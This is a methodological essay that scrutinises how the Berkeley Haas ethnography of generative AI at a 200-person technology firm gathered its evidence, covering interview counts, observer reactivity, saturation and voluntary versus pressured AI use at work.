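# Fieldwork design of the Berkeley Haas study of generative AI at a 200-person technology firm

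## What is the Berkeley Haas study and what has been published?

From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley's Haas School of Business studied how generative AI changed daily work at a US technology company with about 200 employees. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, program code or images in response to written requests. The researchers concluded that the tools had not reduced work. Employees sped up, branched out into new kinds of work and let their jobs spread into breaks and evenings, and in many cases nobody had told them to. *Harvard Business Review* published these findings on 9 February 2026 in the article *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

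Employers buy these tools largely because they are promised the opposite, that AI will draft routine documents and debug code so people have time for better things. A close look at one company can show how that promise might fail, but it can't settle whether the promise holds in general. How much weight the conclusion deserves therefore depends on how Ranganathan and Ye gathered their evidence, and they have published very little about that.

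### The researchers, the firm and the question

Ranganathan is an associate professor at Haas with an affiliation in sociology. She has spent much of her career doing fieldwork in Indian workplaces. Her journal article with Doering, *The (State–Private) Ties That Bind* (2026), follows officials and business representatives through the failure of an industrial crafts park. Ye is a doctoral student at Haas, in the class of 2028. In a Q&A by Haas staff member Laura Counts, Ye describes in the first person being on site, sitting in on meetings and conducting the interviews. The magazine article uses "we" throughout. Ye probably did most of the work at the company, but neither piece describes how the two divided it.

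Readers know the company's country, rough size and sector. They also know that it had people in engineering, product, design, research and operations, and that it paid for enterprise subscriptions to commercial AI tools without requiring anyone to use them. "Technology company" is a loose label that would fit both a maker of payroll software and a robotics start-up, and daily work at the two might have little in common.

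The figure of 200 is the company's headcount, though it is easily mistaken for the sample size. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the research as a study "of 200 employees" in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, a blog entry he published on the same day as the article and under the same title. Ranganathan and Ye report more than 40 interviews but do not say how many people they observed.

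The two researchers wanted to understand how generative AI was shaping everyday practice. "We did not start with a fixed hypothesis," Ye told Counts, about whether AI reduces work or increases it. As Ye watched people and talked to them, a pattern around effort emerged that did not match what most people were saying about AI, and the two saw something worth building a theory on. Starting without a hypothesis is normal in fieldwork, and researchers with no prediction to defend are less likely to see only what confirms it. But if workload became the subject partway through, the two probably did not record how heavy it was at the start. Neither publication gives the month in which the pattern appeared.

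### Some terms

Ye calls the study an ethnography. An ethnographer spends long periods in a setting, watching and talking to people as they live or work. The method came from anthropology, and sociologists have long used it in factories and offices. Here it involved visiting the company two days a week and following its internal communication channels. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer works from a list of topics but can pursue whatever the person brings up.

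Most research on AI at work uses instruments such as surveys and telemetry, neither of which Ranganathan and Ye report using. A survey asks many people the same questions, often a sample chosen to represent a larger population. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey of how US workers are adopting generative AI in their jobs. Telemetry is the record that software automatically makes of what its users do, such as the time they spend in an application or the prompts they send. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), for example, draws on OpenAI's internal data from ChatGPT Enterprise, the workplace version of its chatbot.

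Work intensification, the central term in Ranganathan and Ye's claim, ordinarily means doing more work or spending more effort within working time. For example, a participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of software professionals, said their bosses now assumed that everything went faster, "so they're giving me more work to do in less time." Ranganathan and Ye also apply the term to work that spreads into additional hours. And the pressure they describe came mostly from the employees themselves, who did more because AI made doing more feel possible and often enjoyable.

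### Three forms of intensification

*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* groups its findings under three headings. The first is task expansion, in which workers take on tasks that belonged to others or that nobody would have attempted before. Product managers and designers, for instance, began writing code. Engineers ended up correcting some of that code, coaching colleagues who were "vibe-coding" (describing a program to an AI and letting it write the code) and finishing changes that others had left half done. Task expansion could therefore create extra work even for people who were not keen on AI.

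The researchers describe work done during what used to be short breaks as an example of blurred boundaries between work and non-work. Some employees described sending a "quick last prompt" just before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Others prompted over lunch or while a file loaded. The researchers report that typing a line to a chatbot hardly felt like work, and that some people noticed only in hindsight that their breaks had stopped refreshing them.

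The remaining form is more multitasking. An employee might write code by hand while an AI produced an alternative version, or run several AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) at once. People felt they had a partner, but they also had more unfinished tasks open, had more output to check, and kept switching their attention.

The shared label "intensification" partly obscures the differences between these changes. A designer who learns to code has a broader job, which may not be harder, and someone who prompts at nine in the evening has a longer day. Only the engineer handling several threads at once fits the ordinary meaning of intensification. The authors group the three changes because they argue that each reinforced the others in a cycle. They refer to "many" and "some" workers but do not report how common any of the changes was.

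### The publication record

The first-hand public record consists of two short pieces, the magazine article of 9 February 2026 and the later interview by Counts. Both describe the research as in progress. Both have also been reprinted, the article by the American Association for Physician Leadership and the interview on the University of California's website, but all of these versions report the same study.

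Press coverage has spread the findings without adding to the account of the method. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*, summarized the article for *Fortune* a day after it appeared and added comments from a social worker and a workplace adviser, neither of whom took part in the research. Later stories combine the findings with other research. In November, Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) covered the Berkeley study alongside ActivTrak's analysis of 9,140 knowledge workers, under a headline about people working up to 90 minutes longer a day. That figure does not come from Ranganathan and Ye, who have published no figure for hours.

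Searches of the web, the news and the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no working paper, conference paper or journal article from the study. The searches did not cover the researchers' CVs or SSRN, where management scholars often post drafts, so they could have missed an early version.

A gap of this length does not count against the research. Ranganathan finished the fieldwork for Ranganathan and Benson's *A Numbers Game* (2020), a study of performance tracking in an Indian garment factory, in June 2015, five years before publication. The main fieldwork for Ranganathan's *The Artisan and His Audience* (2018), about how makers of lacquered woodwork set their prices, ended in March 2012, and the article first appeared online in 2017. On that timetable, a journal article about the technology company would arrive around 2030, when the AI tools in it will look very old. Publishing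 early in a magazine makes sense for a subject that moves this fast, but it leaves readers with few details about the method.

### What the record leaves out

The whole description of method in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* runs to two sentences. They give the months, the two days a week, the communication channels, the number of interviews and the departments. The interview with Counts adds some color about what Ye watched and asked. After that the record stops. Ranganathan and Ye have not disclosed:

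- the company's name, or what it makes or sells
- which AI tools the employees used
- how the researchers got into the company, and on what terms
- how they chose the people they interviewed
- the interview guide, meaning the list of topics or questions
- the coding procedure, which in this kind of research means the way investigators label passages in their notes and transcripts so that they can compare them

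The missing company name is the least serious of these omissions. Researchers commonly promise anonymity in return for access, and Ranganathan and Benson do not name their factory either. But they explain that it makes men's suits on 12 production lines, and they describe how workers there earn their pay and how supervisors treat them, so a reader can judge which other factories resemble it. The omission of the tools is more serious, because a chatbot that answers one question at a time and an agent that works alone for an hour lead to different habits. The multitasking finding depends heavily on how many employees had agents.

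How a researcher gets access to a company can affect what she hears and sees. If management invited Ye in, employees may have played down their complaints or exaggerated their enthusiasm for tools the company was paying for. If she came in through friends on one team, she may have seen more of that team's habits than of other teams'. Nothing in the record supports either possibility or lets readers rule it out.

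Much of this is due to the kind of publication. *Harvard Business Review* is a magazine for managers. Its editors choose what to run, and they want a clear finding and something to do about it. A large part of this article is advice on building an "AI practice", meaning norms about when to use AI and when to stop. A peer-reviewed journal sends a manuscript to other specialists, who can insist on more detail or recommend rejection, and its methods section lets skeptical readers work out where the evidence might mislead them. A reviewer would surely have asked how many people the claim that AI tools "consistently" intensified work was based on, and whether there were exceptions. In its one-line summary, the magazine goes further than the article and credits the study with finding "unsustainable hours".

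Ranganathan has written full methods sections before, which makes the comparison fairly direct.

| | Ranganathan and Ye | Ranganathan and Benson | Ranganathan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Undisclosed | Approach to the chief executive through an industry association | Stay at a lodge in the town; sellers welcomed her into their homes |
| Time in the field | April to December 2025, two days a week | June 2014 to June 2015, about three days a week | Eight months in 2011 and 2012, three days a week |
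| Interviews | More than 40 | 40: 26 workers, 4 supervisors, 4 industrial engineers, 6 executives | 22 formal, 50 informal |
| Spread of interviewees | Five departments, no breakdown | By role, with details in an appendix | By religion and size of business |
| Length and recording | Undisclosed | One hour on average, recorded | One hour on average, recorded |
| Notes and transcripts | Undisclosed | More than 200 pages | More than 500 pages |
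| Analysis | Undisclosed | Repeated reading, memos, tracking of patterns over time | Repeated reading, memos, coding in the program Atlas.ti |

The longer accounts also show how the people being studied responded to the researchers. In the garment factory, the field team swiped in each morning with badges like the workers' and ate meals with them, and the workers took them for students doing a class project. In the woodworking town, Ranganathan noticed that sellers often quoted her lower prices on days when she wore handmade jewelry. She reported this in the article and based the buyer categories in her later experiment partly on it. Ye must have affected the people she sat beside, as any observer would, but neither publication discusses this.

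This detail also makes small errors visible. Ranganathan and Benson give the number of interviews as 41 in one paragraph and 40 two paragraphs later, and their breakdown by role adds up to 40. The magazine article gives the number only as "more than 40," which can't be checked this way.

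## What did the researchers observe at the firm?

Ye has given only a brief account of her days at the company. She told Counts that she watched how people structured their days, how they moved between tasks and which tools they chose for each kind of work. In meetings and everyday conversations, she could hear employees debate AI or take it for granted.

### Time on site

Neither publication gives the number of days Ye spent at the company. Both describe eight months of fieldwork, or about 35 weeks, which at two days a week comes to roughly 70 days. This estimate is probably a maximum, since holidays and illness tend to cancel a few visits.

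How Ye divided those 70 days matters more than the total. They would be plenty for studying one team, but not for a company of 200. If she had sat with a different employee each day, she would have reached about a third of the staff, once each. The researchers have not disclosed how many hours she stayed, which teams she covered, which weekdays she came, or whether employees worked from home for part of the week. Remote work would matter because Ye could not observe anyone who was at home on the days she visited, and work and rest are easiest to mix there.

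### What an observer could see

Ye could observe much of the task expansion directly. Someone sitting near the product team could watch a product manager write code, and then watch an engineer explain why it didn't run. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* reports that much of this help happened outside formal code review, in quick consultations at people's desks and in threads on Slack, a workplace chat program. Of all the findings, this one probably gained the most from having a researcher in the building, because a timesheet wouldn't list a five-minute conversation at a desk.

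Ye could watch a designer write code in May 2025 but could not go back to see whether the same designer wrote code in 2022, so evidence of the expansion depends on what people remember. The article also reports that workers absorbed tasks that might once have justified hiring someone. That can't be observed directly. Old staffing plans or a manager's budget could support it, but the researchers mention neither.

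Multitasking is also fairly easy to observe. Ye described people running AI processes in the background while they reviewed code, drafted documents or sat in meetings. An observer who can see the screen can count the open sessions and the switches between them, though the researchers have published no such counts. The strain is harder to see, because an agent the user has forgotten looks much like one they are worrying about. The "sense of always juggling" in the article therefore has to come from what workers said.

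Work and non-work blurred both inside and outside the office. In the office, Ye could have seen people prompting over lunch or while a file loaded, if she was close enough to tell a prompt from a text message. But she also told Counts that people sent prompts in the evening when an idea came to them, and the article describes work spilling into early mornings. Most of that presumably happened at home. Nothing suggests that Ye followed employees there, so the evidence for evening and early-morning work must come from interviews and conversations, or from message records. The claim that AI extended work into more hours of the day depends heavily on this indirect evidence.

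### What the channels could add

The researchers followed the company's internal chat channels, where every message is timestamped. They could therefore see if, for example, a designer asked for help at ten at night and an engineer answered at six the next morning. Those timestamps would be better evidence of long days than anyone's memory.

Late messages would be weak evidence about AI because they show that somebody was working, but not why. A chatbot prompt leaves no trace in the company's channels unless the person posts the result, so detecting it would take telemetry. Software engineers were also sending messages at midnight long before ChatGPT existed, so the researchers would have needed older messages to find a change. Many companies keep years of messages, so such a comparison may have been possible, but the researchers do not report making one.

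They also don't say which channels they followed, whether these included private messages, or whether they worked from an exported archive. "Tracking" could mean that they systematically analyzed thousands of messages, or equally that Ye had a Slack account and read the busier channels most days.

### Checking one source against another

Researchers who use several kinds of evidence often compare them to see whether they agree, which is called triangulation. *Chances for learning intraprofessional collaboration between residents in hospitals*, a study of medical training, lists four types: comparing methods, data sources, investigators and research groups. Ranganathan and Ye had three methods to compare. Ye probably did most of the fieldwork alone, which would have made it harder to compare investigators.

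Combining observation with interviews is useful because people's accounts of their own behavior are unreliable. *Talk Is Cheap*, an article on research methods, uses the term "attitudinal fallacy" for the mistake of inferring what people do from what they say. Sitting beside people as they work can reveal the difference. Interviews can also serve as a check on observation. *Observation and Institutional Ethnography* notes that ethnographers who worry about the effect of their own presence often use interviews to verify what they saw.

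Ye could easily have confirmed the engineers' extra coaching from several sources, since she could watch it at a desk, read about it in Slack and hear about it from both the engineer and the designer. Evening prompting was harder to confirm because she had only people's accounts of it and, at best, some late messages. The article rarely ties a finding to a method, though its wording sometimes suggests one. Some workers "described" sending a last prompt before leaving their desks, which sounds like an interview, but the statement that many prompted during lunch could come from interviews or observation.

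Agreement between the sources is also weaker evidence if they influenced each other. Once Ye had noticed a pattern around effort, she could ask about it in interviews, and an interviewee's remark could change what she looked for the following week. Fieldworkers do this on purpose, and it is a good way to develop an idea, but it is less useful for confirming one because the sources are no longer independent.

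Ye told Counts she was most surprised by a contrast in how people talked. When they described prompting and experimenting, they spoke of momentum and greater capability. When they looked back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect. A researcher who had heard only the first kind of talk would have formed a much more positive impression. It would help to know whether Ye heard the positive accounts at people's desks and the negative ones in interviews, or both within the same hour.

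### The effect of being watched

People may behave differently because someone is studying them. Methodologists call this reactivity, or the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory near Chicago where output rose between 1924 and 1933 among workers whom managers supervised closely for a research program. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covered 19 studies designed to detect such an effect, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve found statistically significant evidence of one. In the eight studies of people who were being watched or knew they were being studied, the odds of the measured behavior were about a fifth higher on average. But the results varied so much that the reviewers doubted there was a single effect, and thought the size depended on the task and setting.

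Being observed could change employees' behavior in ways that bias the findings toward work intensification. An employee sitting next to a researcher who is interested in AI may use the chatbot more often, or work through a coffee break he would normally take. Someone who finishes a report by two o'clock with AI's help is unlikely to spend the afternoon reading about football in front of a visitor whom the company has let in. Free time gained this way would be evidence against the claim that AI doesn't reduce work, but it is easy to hide, and it is what employees had the most reason to hide.

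Ethnographers usually reply that nobody can keep up an act for long. *Navigating Ambiguity and Uncertainty in End-of-Life Care Research Practice*, which draws on six months of fieldwork with each of its research groups, makes this argument. *Observe Before You Leap*, an article on designing health programs, also reports that being observed affects people's behavior less over time. Ye's fieldwork lasted eight months, and employees with deadlines could hardly have kept up an act for her that whole time.

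But Ye was absent for at least three working days out of five, and a hospital study suggests why that might matter. For *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) fitted a German intensive care unit with hand-sanitizer dispensers that recorded every use. A student then openly watched the staff in ten morning sessions of two and a half hours each. During these sessions, staff disinfected their hands on 70% of the occasions when the rules required it. The researchers estimated from dispenser records on other days that the figure was about 53% when the student was absent. (The hourly averages in their paper, 3.9 uses per patient with the student present and 2.6 without, imply an even bigger drop.) The extra hand-cleaning stopped as soon as each session ended. If reactivity starts and stops with the observer's presence like this, running a longer study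 reduces it less than the usual reply assumes.

The comparison is limited because the student was checking staff against a rule they all knew, whereas Ye apparently wasn't scoring anybody. The amount of sanitizer staff used each time also barely changed under observation, which Rahe and colleagues attribute to habit, and typing a prompt while a file loads may be just as automatic. Another hospital study, *Validation of the Work Observation Method By Activity Timing (WOMBAT) method*, tested whether staff socialized less in the first minutes of a 90-minute observation, when they should have been most self-conscious, and found no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring, although staff who stayed self-conscious for the full 90 minutes would have produced the same result.

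People claim that reactivity fades over months more confidently than the direct evidence warrants. In the end-of-life care research, the ethnographer asked participants when the study ended whether his presence had changed their behavior. None thought so, though one reported being a little more self-aware at times. Asking is sensible, but it relies on people noticing changes in themselves, and observation was supposed to avoid that reliance.

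The length of the fieldwork therefore answers only part of the objection. It makes reactivity a poor explanation for half-finished code that engineers had to complete, or for months of juggling agents. It is much weaker evidence against concealed free time, because employees could easily look busy two days a week. Some researchers would treat any performance as evidence. *Using Qualitative Methods to Understand the Interconnections Between Cities and Health*, a review of methods, describes the view that staged behavior reveals how people want others to see them. If employees showed off their agents to Ye, she would have learned something about the prestige of AI at the company, but not how much work anyone did.

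### Perlow's time logs

*The Time Famine* (Perlow, 1999), a study of software engineers, shows how a fieldworker can follow work out of the office. Perlow spent nine months with the software group of a team developing a color laser printer at a large corporation. The group had 17 members, including 12 software engineers who reported to the software manager. She was on site about four days a week, or around 155 days by the same arithmetic as before. That is about nine days per group member, compared with roughly a third of a day per employee at Ye's company.

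Perlow sat in on meetings, ate lunch with the engineers and went with them to happy hours at a local bar. She interviewed all 17 members of the group and 15 other people in the division. She also shadowed each member for at least half a day, writing down every activity as it occurred. Because shadowing took so much labor, she asked the engineers to keep logs as well. On randomly chosen days, three or four of them wore a watch that beeped every hour. From waking up until going to bed, they wrote down at each beep what they had done since the last one. Afterward she went through the log with each engineer and asked who had started every interaction and whether it had been helpful or urgent. The first three rounds produced 35 days of records.

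Engineers had told Perlow that constant interruptions kept them from their real work. The logs showed that they spent close to 60% of their working time alone, but three-quarters of their uninterrupted stretches lasted an hour or less. They rated 96% of their interactions as helpful to someone and only 10% as urgent, so most of the interruptions were useful but could have waited. Many engineers came in early or stayed late to find some quiet, but according to the logs, their stretches of solitary work weren't any longer at those hours than during the day, because their colleagues were there for the same reason.

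One engineer logged more than 12 hours at work on a Wednesday in November. His longest uninterrupted stretch ran from 4:50 to 8:15 p.m., so an observer who left at 5:00 would have missed all but the first ten minutes of it.

Ranganathan and Ye report no logs of this kind. If a dozen employees had each kept a log for three days and noted when they used AI, the researchers could have roughly estimated how much prompting happened in the evening. The logs would still have been self-reports, though written within the hour instead of recalled months later, and they could not have shown what evenings were like before the tools arrived.

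Keeping logs also tires people, so although a researcher's long stay may make them less guarded, it can also make them less diligent. Later in the project, Perlow and the engineers tried "quiet time", hours when nobody was to interrupt anyone else, and she collected another 36 days of logs. By then engineers often turned up with only a few items written down, and she left those logs out of her findings.

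Quiet time did not last. The share of the group who rated their productivity above average fell from 65% in the final phase to 47% a month after it ended, a difference of about three people. Perlow was still around then but no longer involved in scheduling. Six months after the printer's launch, she found that little of the effect remained. She blamed a culture that rewarded people for heroically solving crises, but she also noted that the engineers went back to their old habits once she was no longer there regularly. An organized experiment influences people much more than an observer quietly taking notes, but Perlow's involvement affected how these engineers worked even though they had known her for months.

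## What can some forty interviews establish?

In more than 40 interviews across five departments, Ye asked people to walk her through their workflows, as she told Counts. She then discussed with them what had changed once AI arrived: what they now attempted that they would not have before, how they divided their time, and how they felt at the end of the day. These questions are sensible but lean a little toward added work. Ye mentions asking what people had taken on, but not what they had dropped or finished early. Her unpublished list of topics may well have covered that.

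The 40 interviews may have covered fewer than 40 people. Ye could have interviewed some employees more than once over the eight months, and she would have had good reason to, since a second interview in November could show what had changed since May. If she interviewed ten people twice and the rest once, she would have spoken to only 30 people. The calculations below assume that she interviewed a different person each time.

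About forty interviews is an ordinary number for a management study. *How Many Interviews Do I Need?* (2026) reviewed 562 interview studies from six leading management journals. The median was 46 interviews, and the range was 2 to 682. Like Ranganathan and Ye, the researchers in 84% of the articles did not explicitly justify their number.

### Finding a pattern and counting it

Interviews are much better for discovering that something happens than for measuring how common it is. Suppose that a fifth of the designers have started prompting in the evening, and that Ye interviewed eight designers chosen at random, which is how many she would have if forty interviews were spread evenly over five departments. The chance that none of the eight does this is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so she would have about an 83% chance of meeting at least one designer who does.

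Those are good odds for eight conversations, but they fall quickly for rarer experiences. If one designer in twenty had the habit, the probability would be only 34%. The calculation also assumes that everyone with the habit mentions it. If only half of them did, the 83% would fall to 57%.

The same reasoning applies to exceptions. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* describes nobody whose workload shrank. If one employee in twenty had gained a free afternoon a week from AI, a random sample of 40 employees would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. So if such employees were that common, Ye probably met at least one, but it is harder to know whether they told her about their free afternoons.

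Measuring prevalence takes far more people. If 20 of 40 randomly chosen employees, out of 200, report feeling busier than before AI, the best estimate for the whole company is 50%. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate varies by chance from sample to sample, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40, or 7.9 percentage points. It shrinks to 7.1 because the 40 people make up a fifth of the company. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives the usual 95% range, about 36% to 64%, or 72 to 128 employees. If four of eight people in a single department reported feeling busier, the range for that department would be very roughly 20% to 80%.

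Ranganathan and Ye do not report choosing interviewees at random, which fieldworkers seldom do. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, distrust formulas like the first one because they assume a random sample and a known prevalence, and interviewers usually have neither. The figures here are best treated as a favorable case. If Ye mostly interviewed people who were keen to talk about AI, her interviews could misrepresent the firm by more than any of these ranges suggest.

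The article's wording doesn't help much. The "several participants" who felt no less busy could be four people out of 40, or twelve.

### Saturation

Qualitative researchers usually defend their sample size by citing saturation, the point at which new interviews stop yielding new themes. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) set out to find when that point arrives. They had 60 interviews with sex workers in Ghana and Nigeria about how women discuss sex and how truthfully they answer researchers' questions about it. They went through the transcripts six at a time and recorded each new code, or label. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, 80 of them in the first six interviews and 100 in the first twelve. The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five more.

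Later tests mostly agree. Hennink and Kaiser reviewed them and found that, leaving out a few outliers, researchers reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews. By that standard, 40 interviews are plenty for the three broad forms of intensification that Ranganathan and Ye report. Broad themes appear early. Guest and colleagues thought their first six interviews already contained enough to support the four large themes they ended up with.

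Forty interviews are less adequate for comparing departments. Guest and colleagues suggest about twelve people for each group being compared, so five departments would need about 60. The women in the West African study also had similar lives and answered the same questions in the same order. *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) suggests nine interviews for identifying themes and 24 for grasping their full meaning. Ye could easily learn from eight product managers that they had begun writing code, but eight people from operations would probably be too few to show whether AI had changed their work less than other departments' work.

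Ye's questions probably changed too, since she noticed the pattern around effort only during the fieldwork. Guest and colleagues warn that the point of saturation keeps moving when an interviewer continues to add new questions. If Ye started asking closely about effort in August, perhaps 25 of the interviews bear on the main finding. The earlier ones would not support it, but they would not contradict it either, since someone who never mentions a thing has not denied it.

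Some sociologists, including Mario Small, object to judging interview studies by their size at all. *How Many Interviews Do I Need?* cites Small's work with Calarco against treating a preset number as a "precondition for quality". Small sees an interview study as a series in which each interview tests what earlier ones suggested, not as a small survey. If a designer says that the engineers keep fixing her code, for example, the interviewer then goes to find those engineers. A few interviews linked in this way can explain more than 50 unconnected ones.

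This is a good answer to anyone who thinks 40 interviews are too few. It doesn't support the claim that AI tools "consistently" intensified work, which is about how often something happens. It also makes it more important to know how Ye chose the next person to interview, whether she looked for employees who might contradict her, and why she stopped when she did. The researchers have published none of these details.

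### Talk and behavior

Ye collected what her interviewees said, so however well she chose them, the interviews are open to the attitudinal fallacy, the error of inferring what people do from what they say. The best-known example in Jerolmack and Khan's *Talk Is Cheap* is from the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. In 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, the travelers were refused once. Six months later, LaPiere asked the same proprietors whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes. *Talk Is Cheap* also cites a hiring study by Pager and Quillian. Employers' survey answers implied that they would call back a Black applicant with a criminal record 61.7% of the time, but they called back 14.7% of such men who applied.

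LaPiere's proprietors and the employers were predicting what they would do in an imagined situation, whereas Ye asked about work that people did every day, so neither example closely matches Ye's interviews. But Jerolmack and Khan also cite evidence on ordinary self-reports. Americans report going to church about twice as often as they do. In a 1950s study, factory workers exaggerated how often they attended union meetings. The researcher concluded that they had answered a slightly different question, about how often they pictured themselves attending or thought it proper to attend.

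In both cases people erred toward what those around them approved of. At a technology company that probably means being busy, capable and good with new tools. An employee sounds more ambitious saying that AI lets her take on more work than saying that it lets her leave work early. This kind of error would bias the interviews toward the researchers' conclusion.

Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, replied that the match between words and behavior is too narrow a test. They prefer to ask what each method is good for. Interviews can show how people feel, what their work means to them, and what circumstances, invisible to an observer, they are responding to. Two engineers might both stay until eight, one because he is enjoying himself and the other because he is afraid of losing his job, and they would look the same to an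 observer. Lamont and Swidler also point out that a researcher who observes people's daily lives creates an artificial situation, just as an interviewer does.

Tavory's *Interviews and Inference* (2020) recounts another reply, that talk is itself a kind of action. Jerolmack and Khan accept this but deny that anyone can infer other actions from it. For example, an engineer's complaint about his workload is real, but showing that the workload is heavy requires separate evidence.

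The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Jerolmack and Khan value interviews for learning about emotions and about practices researchers cannot watch, and Lamont and Swidler concede that interviews yield less accurate facts than direct observation. Both pairs would presumably believe Ye's interviewees about feeling stretched, but neither would use the interviews alone to measure anyone's hours.

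This distinction matters because the magazine article mixes claims about behavior with claims about experience. A faster pace, a wider range of tasks and longer days are claims about behavior, and Ye could check only some of them by watching. Feeling busier is a claim about experience. The article ends its account of the findings with a quote from an engineer who had expected AI to save time: "You just work the same amount or even more." If he worked the same amount, AI had neither reduced nor increased his work. He could also have felt much busier while working the same number of hours.

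### Momentum and strain

Ye was most surprised by a contrast in how people talked about their work. They described momentum while prompting but strain when they reflected on it. She gave Counts a plausible explanation: each short burst of work with AI feels good, but the bursts add up and wear people down.

Other explanations fit the same interviews. Employees may have been enthusiastic about the tool but strained by the job, since people can like a tool while a deadline or a difficult manager exhausts them. The two accounts may also have come from different people. If designers described the momentum and the engineers who repaired their code described the strain, then strain did not build up over time in the people who were enthusiastic. Ye's wording suggests that she means the same people, but she also said that the different tone only "sometimes" emerged, and she gave no numbers.

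Employees' reflective accounts are not necessarily truer than the momentum they feel while working. Jerolmack and Khan recount a case that supports this. Two earlier sociologists, Dean and Whyte, described a young housewife who tells an interviewer that she believes in careful budgeting, then buys a dress she hasn't budgeted for while shopping with a friend she competes with. Dean and Whyte saw no sense in asking which was her real attitude, because what people say and what they do both depend heavily on the situation. Similarly, an employee could be energized at her keyboard and weary in a meeting room with a researcher who has just asked how she feels at the end of the day.

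Lamont and Swidler favor interviews, but they give a reason to be careful with the reflective account in particular. Interviews encourage people to turn their experiences into a coherent story, which makes the past seem to have had a direction that it lacked at the time. That could apply to the interviewees who realized only in hindsight that their breaks no longer refreshed them. Ye would hear much the same answer from people who had noticed a real change too gradual to feel as it happened and from people who were tired for several reasons but settled on AI when she asked what had changed after it arrived.

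### Remembering work before AI

When interviewees described change to Ye, they were comparing the present with their memory of the past. She started her fieldwork in April 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out, and the researchers do not report when employees began using AI. An employee who began in early 2023 would have had to recall how they worked at least two years earlier, and one who joined the company in 2024 may never have worked there without AI.

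Jerolmack and Khan point out that people routinely give inaccurate accounts of what they did in the past. Lamont and Swidler reply that a fieldworker who only watches will hear little about earlier times, so an interviewer may learn at least as much about them. This is true, but a memory can still be inaccurate when it is the only source available.

The reliability of these memories depends on what people had to remember. A designer surely knows whether she wrote code before she had AI, and the company's records of code changes could show if she were wrong. Of the three findings, task expansion is therefore the least vulnerable to faulty memory. Hardly anyone could report how many tasks they had open on a typical Tuesday in 2022, or how often they answered messages over lunch. They would have to guess, and might well base their guesses on how they feel now. A worn-out engineer may remember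 his old lunch breaks as longer than they were, while one who has got used to the new pace may have forgotten that he ever took a full hour.

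## Why does it matter that AI use was optional?

The company paid for subscriptions to commercial AI tools but did not require employees to use them. Ye told Counts that staff had "broad access". The researchers have not disclosed how many employees used the tools, or whether managers encouraged AI use, tracked it or considered it in performance reviews. Only the use of AI was optional, so employees who never used it could still have faced tight deadlines from their managers.

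Even this limited fact helps rule out one explanation for the extra work. If the company had ordered everyone to use AI, that might have created the work, because people would have spent time learning tools they didn't want and typing prompts to satisfy a rule. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* reports that employees did more on their own initiative. If that is right, an order to use AI cannot be the whole cause, because the company never gave one. But the article says only that people "often" did more without being asked, so managers presumably asked some of them.

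### Pressure without an order

Workers can feel considerable pressure to use AI even without a formal mandate, as Amazon shows. The company denied requiring workers to use AI, according to Ragan's *Amazon’s AI push runs into employee friction*, but employees told the *Guardian* that they felt pressed to use it and that this made more work for everyone. Amazon also wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, The Decoder reported, citing the *Financial Times*, and it ranked employees by their use of tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process. Amazon told staff that the rankings would not affect performance reviews. Several worried that managers were watching anyway, Roytburg (2026) noted in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management complained that they weren't using AI enough.

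The record contains no evidence that Ye's company did anything like this, and smaller employers may press people less. *From Gains to Strains* (Feng, Afroz and Sarma, 2025), a survey of 442 software developers, found that those in larger organizations reported more pressure to use AI. But "did not mandate" could describe either company, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of how free people felt.

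Colleagues can create pressure to use AI without management's involvement. Munis (2026) reported that an employee at Meta independently built a leaderboard of the company's heaviest AI users, with titles such as "Token Legend". In a company of 200, people can feel this pressure without a leaderboard, for example when one designer posts a working AI-built prototype in Slack and the other designers see what they could be doing.

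People may also respond to expectations that nobody has stated. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer about inflating their own AI use to avoid being seen using too few tokens. Fear of losing a job could have a similar effect. A *Washington Post* article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), cites a Stanford report in which a third of the organizations surveyed expected AI-related staff cuts within a year. Other employees may simply be ambitious. Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish* gives the example of a start-up whose staff work punishing hours in exchange for shares. Ranganathan and Ye have not disclosed whether employees at the company they studied held any shares.

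The researchers emphasize enjoyment as a motive, but workers motivated by fear would need a different remedy. The short, deliberate pauses the article recommends might help someone who got carried away with a prototype, but they would do little for someone who expects layoffs.

### When extra work stops being voluntary

Ranganathan and Ye describe a cycle that begins when people choose to use AI. It speeds up some tasks, and colleagues get used to the new speed. To keep up, people rely on AI more, which leads them to attempt more, and their workload grows again. According to the article, expectations rose mainly because of what people saw around them, not necessarily because anyone made explicit demands. Ye told Counts that extra effort eventually "becomes standard performance".

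By that stage, "voluntary" is a doubtful description, yet the article uses the word in its warning that managers may overlook the added load. The same work could be voluntary at first and less so later. For example, a designer might code for fun in May but do it in November because her team relies on it. Neither publication dates any step of the cycle or reports how many employees reached the later stage.

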